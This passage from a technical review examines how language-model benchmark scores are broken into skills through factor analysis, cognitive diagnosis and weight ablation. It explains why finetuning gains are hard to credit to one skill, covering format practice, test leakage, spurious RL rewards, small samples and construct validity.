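Here z is model i's score on test j, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. θ is the model's score on factor c, and λ is the test's loading, or how strongly the test depends on that factor. The last term is the part of the score that the factors don't explain. If two tests load 0.9 and 0.8 on one factor and share no others, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

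The table doesn't show what the factor behind word problems and algebra is, because several explanations could produce the same scores. The obvious one is mathematical reasoning, but A and B could also be the only models trained on worked solutions, or the only ones that reliably print a final number where the scoring program expects it.

The factors aren't unique either. Describing the four models by their overall strength and by how much better they are at mathematics than at reading would fit the table equally well. Researchers usually choose the version in which each test depends mainly on one factor, because it is easier to interpret. The factors also depend on which tests are included. If the table had only one mathematics test, there would be no mathematics factor, because a factor captures only what several tests share.

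Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on their 27 labelled tests and found three factors that together explained 82 percent of the variance. They named these factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. GSM8K word problems and abstract pattern puzzles loaded strongly on the reasoning factor, but so did a test of recognizing toxic comments. The two tests labelled deductive loaded on it only weakly. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the factor mainly represents complex inductive reasoning, and acknowledge that interpreting factors is "somewhat subjective". The factor model fit the data rather poorly, although a second method better suited to small samples gave similar groups.

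Based on the published scores, two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, account for about 78 percent of the variance in the reasoning factor. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while the next model scored 1.04 and the average was zero. Almost any test on which both did unusually well would therefore load on the factor, whatever the test measured.

This weakens the study's evidence about finetuning. Instruction-tuned models tended to have higher reasoning scores (r = 0.44) and lower language modelling scores (r = −0.50). But at the three smaller sizes of GPT-3, the original and instruction-tuned versions had nearly the same reasoning scores:

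| GPT-3 version | Original | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | −0.57 | −0.54 |
| Babbage | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| Curie | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Davinci | −0.02 | 3.11 (text-davinci-002) |

Only the largest version differed much, and according to Webb and colleagues, text-davinci-002 had also had extra training on code. The higher score therefore can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 proposed names for the factors from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. Two entailment tests, QNLI (0.92) and RTE (0.89), load most strongly on the factor called "entailment and bias", but a test of social bias (0.73), MMLU (0.64) and a grammar test (0.57) also load on it.

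Other entailment tests, including MNLI and one based on legal contracts, load on a different factor called "general NLU" (natural language understanding). Maimon and colleagues think QNLI requires finer-grained inference than MNLI. Difficulty could also explain the split, since they suggest that the legal test loads on the general factor partly because it is relatively simple and models score highly on it. Models that are good at one entailment test aren't always good at another, so an average over entailment tests may not measure a single ability.

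The eight factors changed little when the team removed single tasks or a random 30 percent of the models. This shows that the pattern is stable, but the names given to the factors could still be wrong. All 60 models were instruction-tuned, so the study can't show how the factors differ before and after finetuning.

Researchers disagree on how many factors explain benchmark scores, and the number they find depends on which models and tests they include. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about 5,000 models in which a single factor explained 79 percent of the variance across six benchmarks.

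### Cognitive diagnosis

Cognitive diagnosis comes from educational testing. If a teacher knows which skills each exam question requires, a pupil's right and wrong answers suggest which skills the pupil lacks. Arda and colleagues applied this idea to 3,811 language models and 9,523 items from five benchmarks, which cover mathematics (MATH), varied reasoning puzzles (BBH), graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning about stories (MuSR) and instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval).

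First, GPT-4o-mini read each item and listed the skills needed to solve it, about three on average. This gave 13,276 different descriptions, which a clustering program merged into 100 skills according to how similar their wording was. The researchers then trained a statistical model on the language models' right and wrong answers. It estimates the probability that model i answers item j correctly as

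$$p(S_{ij}=1)=\sigma\!\Big(f\big(\alpha_j\,(\theta_i-d_j)\odot q_j\big)\Big).$$

The calculation subtracts the item's difficulty on each skill, d, from the model's mastery of that skill, θ. The vector q contains a 1 for each skill the item requires and a 0 for every other skill, so multiplying by it removes the irrelevant ones. The number α measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A small neural network, f, combines the results, and the function σ turns its output into a probability. The network is designed so that greater mastery of a skill never lowers this probability.

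For example, if a model's mastery of three skills is 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and an item's difficulties for those skills are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, the differences are 0.3, −0.3 and 0.4. If the item requires only the first two skills, the third difference is set to zero. Multiplying by α = 0.5 gives 0.15, −0.15 and 0 as the inputs to f. The model is strong enough on the first skill but too weak on the second, and f determines how much the first makes up for the second.

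Some items depend more than others on a model having mastered every skill they test. One puzzle about trading books required keeping track of both events and objects. Models that had mastered both skills solved it 74 percent of the time, compared with 22 to 33 percent for models that had mastered only one. On an item that asked for dialogue in Urdu with a word limit, models that had mastered only word limits succeeded 97 percent of the time.

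Arda and colleagues had three people with engineering degrees check 780 pairings of a skill with an item, and a majority accepted 83.6 percent. The annotators judged only whether the item required the named skill, so, as with skill-slices, the check can't show whether the labels leave out other required skills.

Some of the merged skills are also hard to interpret. One cluster of 451 items is named "Quadratic Formula", but neither of the two examples Arda and colleagues print for it requires that formula. One is to find the values of x for which √(√(x² − 16) − 3) is defined, which only requires seeing that x² must be at least 25. The labels also depend on what the labelling model is given. When GPT-4o-mini was given a reference solution as well as the question, its labels changed considerably more than they did between two runs without the solution.

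Arda and colleagues retrained their statistical model from different starting points, and the skill scores barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96. To check whether the scores measure something specific, they tested how well a language model's score on a skill predicted its accuracy on new items that require it, after removing the effect of the language model's broader results. For the first two rows, they repeated the test with the skill labels shuffled among items of the same benchmark.

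| Broader results removed | Remaining correlation | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | – |

The scores for the 100 skills contain some information beyond benchmark averages, but almost none beyond the averages for the 38 subtasks, which are groups of similar items within a benchmark, such as one type of puzzle. The skills may therefore mostly redescribe how models do on familiar types of question.

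### Base and instruction-tuned models compared

Arda and colleagues also used the skill scores to compare 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. After instruction tuning, average estimated mastery rose by more than 0.01 for 38 skills and fell by more than 0.01 for 36. Because they tested 100 skills, they set the significance threshold at p < 0.0005 instead of 0.05, and the differences for 14 skills were significant.

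The instruction-tuned models scored higher on 11 of the 14 skills, and most of those 11 involved following instructions. They scored lower on the other three, by at most 0.06. Scores on the skills that come mainly from IFEval rose by an average of 0.126. Scores on skills from the mathematics and science benchmarks changed little or fell slightly in most model families, and scores on those from the story benchmark fell in every family.

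This is consistent with the earlier evidence that general instruction tuning improves the form of an answer more than the reasoning. But Arda and colleagues compared existing models and didn't control how developers trained them, so they can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned versions may have received very different amounts of mathematics or reasoning data, and averaging over all 81 pairs could hide large changes in a few. The comparison also doesn't separate supervised finetuning from reinforcement learning, and a skill that didn't meet the strict threshold may still have changed.

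### Disabling part of a model

The methods described so far use only a model's answers. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) instead disabled some of a model's weights and measured which benchmark scores fell. They began with ten abilities, including analogical, deductive and spatial reasoning, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten specialists checked a sample and matched 92.2 percent of its questions to the intended ability.

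For each ability, Kim and colleagues estimated how important every weight w was for answering the questions, using

$$\text{importance}(w)\approx\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\cdot w\right|,$$

where L is the loss on those questions. This approximates how much the loss would change if w were zero. They then set the most important 1.024 percent of the weights in the feed-forward layers to zero and ran ten benchmarks. They measured the effect as

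$$\text{impact}=\frac{\text{score before}-\text{score after}}{\text{score before}-\text{chance score}}.$$

For example, Llama 3.1 8B solved 77.3 percent of GSM8K word problems. Disabling the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered this to 74.2 percent. Guessing would score about zero, so the impact was 3.1 points out of 77.3, or 0.04. Disabling the weights for recalling details from a passage lowered the score slightly more, to 73.5 percent, for an impact of 0.05.

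Other benchmarks also depended most on skills other than the ones they are usually said to test. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended most on the weights for temporal and commonsense reasoning, and only modestly on those for deduction. CommonsenseQA depended most on the weights for inductive reasoning. Disabling some abilities raised LogiQA scores by 1 or 2 points. Kim and colleagues attribute this to interference from irrelevant knowledge, but changes this small could also be noise.

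A drop in score doesn't prove that a benchmark requires the disabled ability, because the same weights may serve several purposes. Some of the important weights may have helped with multiple-choice questions in general, since all ten sets of questions had four options.

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other models and compared each benchmark's ability profiles across models, on a scale where 1 means identical. They describe the average similarity of 0.64 as broadly consistent, which is generous, since two profiles that each depended equally on two abilities and shared only one would score 0.5. The results are good evidence that benchmark labels aren't a reliable guide to the abilities being tested, but weaker evidence for any particular list of abilities to replace them.

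### Uses of skill breakdowns

Skill scores can be used to choose a model for each question. Arda and colleagues used them to predict which of their 3,811 models was most likely to answer each of 1,905 new questions correctly. The chosen models were right 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 61.6 percent for the strongest single model. A simpler method, which chose the model that had done best on the ten most similar questions, scored 62.1 percent. The skill scores therefore seem to add useful information beyond similarity between questions.

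Moayeri and colleagues gained up to 3.2 percent by choosing among three models in a similar way. But these gains depend on having data about the kind of question being asked. When Arda and colleagues left IFEval and MuSR out of training, their method did worse on IFEval than choosing a model at random.

A breakdown can also guide the choice of training data. In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to list the skills a smaller model had failed to apply in its solutions to problems that were difficult for it. They then finetuned the smaller model on existing problems that required those skills, or on new ones that GPT-4o-mini wrote. For comparison, they also chose or wrote problems similar in content to the difficult ones.

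In one example, the model handled the geometry of an ellipse correctly but failed to solve the final equation. Matching by content produced another question about ellipses, while matching by missing skill produced an equation to solve. The table shows percentage scores on MATH for Llama 3.2 3B, which had already been instruction-tuned.

| Finetuning data | MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 44.0 |
| The original MATH training set | 44.8 |
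| Existing problems with similar content | 46.0 |
| Existing problems requiring the missing skills | 51.5 |
| New problems with similar content | 48.8 |
| New problems requiring the missing skills | 50.2 |

Targeting missing skills gave an advantage of 5.5 points with existing problems but only 1.4 with new ones. After reinforcement learning on the same MATH training set, the advantages were 1.8 and 1.3 points, respectively. Models most often lacked basic skills, such as solving equations and handling algebraic expressions. A model can evidently score fairly well on competition problems while making many mistakes in elementary steps.

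Forecasting is a third use. *Sloth* (2024) describes a way to predict a model's scores on many benchmarks from its size and the amount of its training data. A single formula for all models usually predicts poorly, because models from different developers can score very differently even with similar computing budgets. The method instead estimates a small number of underlying skills from public leaderboard data, combining information across benchmarks and model families. It accurately predicted the performance of large models, and the predicted skills helped forecast results on more complex tasks involving coding and emotional intelligence.

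Maimon and colleagues consider this approach effective for prediction but say it doesn't aim to find stable or easily interpreted skills. *Sloth*, however, presents its predictions as interpretable. Accurate forecasts can't settle this disagreement, because factors that fit the scores equally well can have quite different interpretations.

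## Why a gain is hard to credit to one skill

If a model's score on a spatial reasoning test rises from 40 to 60 percent after finetuning, the model may have become better at spatial reasoning. It may also have learned how the test works, recalled answers from its training data, or improved at something else the items require. Part of the rise may be chance. Researchers have found examples of all of these, and each requires a different control.

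### Practice on the form of the test

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) describe how developers use knowledge about a test to decide how to train a model, for instance by adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. The researchers call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as cheating, since the model need never see a test item, but it makes models hard to compare.

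The team tested 56 base models on MMLU exam questions and GSM8K word problems. Developers began to report such practices in late 2023, so the team divided the models at November of that year and fitted

$$A=\alpha\,\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\varepsilon.$$

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, r is the score from guessing, and ε is noise. Scores start to rise when log C passes c_e, and α is how fast they rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one pretrained with the same computing power. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

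They then finetuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. On both tests, the newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant. They also recreated the original gap between older models and finetuned copies of them, then removed it by finetuning both the copies and the originals.

The evidence that format matters is strongest for MMLU, because the team could change the format without changing the questions. Newer models led when the prompt listed four lettered options, but not when the team compared the likelihoods of the answers themselves. On ARC (school science) and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead under the usual likelihood scoring, but they had a large one after the team rewrote the items with lettered options.

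The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model both mathematics and the form of the answers. The equal scores show that older models could catch up with fairly little training, but those models may not have had the skill beforehand.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to prepare models for benchmarks without a training set. They first used reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer, then continued on the test questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. In published results, finetuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat their base model by an average of 27 points. The gap almost vanished after Wang and Heckel prepared all the models this way, although a version finetuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1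 kept its lead.

Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. However, their preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, and rewarding the majority answer can make a model more reliable on problems it already tends to get right. The result is good evidence of elicitation, since the base model needed only one correct answer to catch up, but it doesn't show that the model learned only the format.

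The test format can also change when a skill seems to appear during pretraining. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports tests of the same facts in several formats. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but at negated multiple-choice questions only after 868,000. Researchers who used only the last format would conclude that the model learned these facts about 12 times later in training than the sentence-completion results indicate.

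### Leaked test items

A model can also score well because its training data contained the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60 percent of a problem and checking whether they could write the rest word for word. The table shows how often the models succeeded.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
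| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. Many of the problems were almost certainly in its training data.

These leaks affect some of the evidence about reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models could solve nearly all of MATH500 within 256 attempts, and memorized solutions may have helped. But the base models also overtook the models trained with reinforcement learning on Minerva, where Wu and colleagues found almost no sign of leaks. Memorization therefore probably doesn't fully explain the base models' results, although Wu and colleagues didn't test the 32-billion-parameter model that produced the clearest Minerva result.

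The completion test can miss leaks, because a model may have seen a paraphrase of a problem or may remember the answer but not the problem's exact wording. Developers can instead search their training data for overlap with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. This check of the new training tasks is thorough, but it doesn't cover the data the base model was trained on earlier.

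Deliberately creating a leak is a more direct way to measure its effect. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, researchers added five copies of test items from GSM8K and a programming benchmark to the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token pretraining extension. The leaked items raised scores sharply at first, but the advantage shrank as pretraining continued on other text. The effect of a leak therefore depends on when it happened. For most questions about reasoning, the simplest control is to write or generate new problems after training has ended.

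### Gains from meaningless rewards

Reinforcement learning should teach a model to solve problems only if the rewards depend on how well it solves them. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. The table shows how much each reward raised the model's score on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
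|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (each response had a 50 percent chance) | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the expected box | 13.8 |

Correct rewards therefore raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random ones. The wrong and random rewards almost never helped models outside the Qwen family, and sometimes made them worse. The OLMo 2 models improved significantly only when the rewards were correct. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards clearly did better even for Qwen, while the other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

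Random rewards can change a model because GRPO, the training method the team used, limits how far each update can move a token's probability, a rule known as clipping. Suppose the limit is 20 percent in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the range is 0.4 to 0.6. If the probability leaves this range, clipping blocks updates that would push it further out but allows those that bring it back. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping then acts only when the probability falls below the lower limit of 0.68, and it can only push the probability back up. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen a model's existing habits.

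Shao et al. and Wu et al. both describe this effect but disagree about which behaviors it strengthens in Qwen. Shao et al. point to Qwen's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Before training, 65 percent of its answers contained such code, and 60.9 percent of those were right, compared with 28.0 percent of the answers without code. After training with meaningless rewards, more than 90 percent of its answers contained code.

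Using code more often can account for only part of the gain. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, using code 90 percent of the time would have raised the overall score from 49.4 to 57.6 percent. Using it every time would have raised the score to 60.9 percent, an 11.5-point gain that is about half the gain from random rewards.

Wu and colleagues argue that the training mainly helped Qwen recall leaked answers. They generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. These results fit their explanation, but the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in being pure calculations, with rewards that gave partial credit for close answers. Random rewards might have failed because Qwen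 had no useful behavior to strengthen on such problems, even if recall played no part in the earlier gains.

Other studies haven't settled the matter:

- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of clipping under random rewards mainly to changes in how varied the model's outputs are. The paper reports that its training problems came from datasets that Qwen2.5-Math's developers do not list among their sources. That makes leaks in the training problems less likely, but the test problems need a separate check.
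- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorized answers to particular layers of the model. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, which could also happen if the model had learned to solve it.

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template considerably lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model had without the template. Shao's team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 percent compared with the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat its base model when the base model is given solved examples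 or asked to reason step by step, since better prompting requires no training. Researchers who want to credit a gain to correct rewards should also train the same model with random rewards.

### Chance and many comparisons

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if it uses too few items. If a model answers a share p of n items correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

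If a model scores 50 percent on a 50-item test, the standard error is about 7 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval extends roughly 14 points either way. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 2,500 items.

Testing a model on the same items before and after finetuning helps, because the items that neither or both versions solve cancel out. Suppose a model solves 25 of 50 items before finetuning and 30 afterwards, gaining 8 and losing 3. Its score rises by 10 percentage points, but if gains and losses were equally likely, 11 changes would split at least this unevenly about 23 percent of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence of any improvement.

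Splitting a test by skill makes the problem worse because it leaves few items for each skill. In Arda and colleagues' study, 36 percent of the 100 skills had fewer than ten items. With ten items and 50 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. Comparing 81 pairs of models doesn't remove this error, because every pair answers the same items.

Testing many skills also produces false findings. If finetuning changed none of 100 skills, testing each at the 5 percent level would still find about five significant changes on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be more than 99 percent. Arda and colleagues therefore used a much stricter threshold, which makes the 14 differences they found unlikely to be flukes. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used a milder correction, which limits the expected share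 of false findings among those reported.

### Skills measured on the same items

Suppose a benchmark has 60 items labelled "spatial" and 60 labelled "deductive", and 50 items have both labels. Before finetuning, a model solves 30 of the 50 shared items and 6 of the 10 items with only one label for each skill, so it scores 60 percent on both skills. Finetuning then improves only its spatial reasoning. The model now solves 40 of the shared items and 8 of the purely spatial ones, but still solves 6 of the purely deductive ones.

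The spatial score rises to 80 percent and the deductive score to 77 percent. A reader would conclude that finetuning taught both skills, although deductive reasoning didn't change. Only the ten items unique to each skill could separate the two, and two extra correct answers out of ten could easily be chance. ALERT's entailment and causal scores had the same problem because they shared three of their four datasets.

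Skill labels can also overlap with a benchmark's format. Of Arda and colleagues' 100 skills, 30 appeared in only one benchmark, including 13 that appeared only in IFEval. If a model improves on one of those 13, we can't tell from the data whether it improved at the skill or at IFEval's kind of question.

### Items that need several skills

Separate items wouldn't solve the problem completely, because most items need more than one skill. Suppose that a spatial item requires a model to understand the description, combine the relations and give its answer in the permitted form. If the model does these correctly 90, 80 and 50 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, its accuracy is

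$$0.9\times0.8\times0.5=0.36.$$

If finetuning raises the last figure to 95 percent, accuracy rises to 68 percent, even though the model is no better at combining relations. If finetuning instead makes the model perfect at combining relations, accuracy rises only to 45 percent. Improving the weakest skill usually has the largest effect, whichever skill the item is labeled as testing. In He and colleagues' ellipse problem, for example, practice in algebra could raise a geometry score.

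When two skills improve together, there may be no correct way to divide the gain between them. Suppose a test item requires two skills, and finetuning raises the model's reliability on each from 50 to 80 percent. Accuracy rises from 25 to 64 percent, a gain of 39 points. Whichever skill improved first would add 15 points, and the other would add 24, because 9 of the points appear only when both skills have improved.

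Testing each skill separately helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because Qu's models could use an operation in whole solutions that they couldn't perform in isolation.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, warns that weak links between tasks and the abilities they supposedly measure can lead to poorly supported claims, and offers a checklist for benchmark designers. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), most AI researchers still report benchmark results as if they were the same as capabilities.

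Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that MMLU's usual format tests skill at answering multiple-choice questions as well as knowledge, so a higher score doesn't necessarily reflect more knowledge. Entailment tests have a similar weakness when a classifier can do well on them without the premise.

Two tests that measure the same skill and little else should rank models in much the same order. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) note in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that even benchmarks for similar skills often rank models differently. Before testing 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, they gave every model the same finetuning for that benchmark. Papernotes, a site that summarizes research, reports that the average agreement between rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then agreed on which of two models was better 88 percent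 of the time on average, up from 76 percent.

This makes it easier to choose a model, but not to identify skills. The average covers all 24 benchmarks, including those meant to test different things. If they all rank models similarly after preparation, they may mostly measure general strength, and a gain on one would be weak evidence of improvement in the skill it is named after.

### A design that could support the claim

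To find out whether finetuning teaches models to track positions through several steps, researchers would first need to control what the models learned in pretraining. They could train models from scratch on two versions of a corpus, one with passages that require combining positions and one without, and keep everything else the same.

Comparing existing models takes less compute than training new ones and can suggest what to test. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues examined 92 base models and found that those with more than about 20 to 25 percent code in their pretraining data tended to do better at programming but worse at language tasks. These models differ in many ways at once, so the team also pretrained its own 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures of data. The results largely supported the pattern. The team says causal claims require such experiments.

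The experiment should include several model families, with more than one training run for each. Two sizes of Qwen wouldn't be enough, because Qwen and other models responded so differently to random rewards. Within each family, one group of models would train on problems that require combining positions. A control group would train on the same descriptions, with answers in the same form, but every answer would be a position given directly in the text. Both groups would then get the same practice with the format.

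Four test sets could help tell the main explanations apart. The age problems in the last row would use the same sums as the spatial ones, but with statements such as "Ana is three years older than Ben" instead of distances.

| Test set | Format practice | Leaked items | Better at chaining steps in general | Better at tracking positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published spatial test | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
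| New spatial problems, same format | Rises | No change | Rises | Rises |
| New spatial problems, new format | No change | No change | Rises | Rises |
| New age problems, new format | No change | No change | Rises | No change |

Real results would probably be a mixture, so the researchers should choose one main comparison in advance. With the two test sets in a new format, they could calculate

$$(S_{\text{target}}-S_{\text{control}})-(A_{\text{target}}-A_{\text{control}}),$$

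where S is the gain on spatial problems, A is the gain on age problems, and the labels refer to the two finetuning groups. If the target group gained 30 points on spatial problems and 12 on age problems, and the control group gained 10 and 8, the result would be 16 points. That would be the part of the gain specific to tracking positions. With 1,000 problems in each set, the standard error of a single score would be at most 1.6 points.

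This comparison can show that finetuning improved the skill, but not whether the model could already use it occasionally. To find that out, the researchers would need to sample many answers from the base model, giving it solved examples and room to reason in writing. The answers should also be hard to guess. StepGame's nine relations would be too easy to guess, as entailment labels are, but if the model had to give an exact position on a 101-by-101 grid of points, 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 0.6 percent of the time.

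If the base model and the control group still failed after many attempts in every reasonable format, while the target group solved new problems in a new format, that would be good evidence that finetuning taught the skill. If the base model sometimes succeeded, finetuning more likely elicited a skill the model already had. Comparing the two pretraining corpora would then show whether that early success depended on passages that require combining positions. For now, this experiment is practical mainly with small models, and larger ones might learn the same skill at a different stage.
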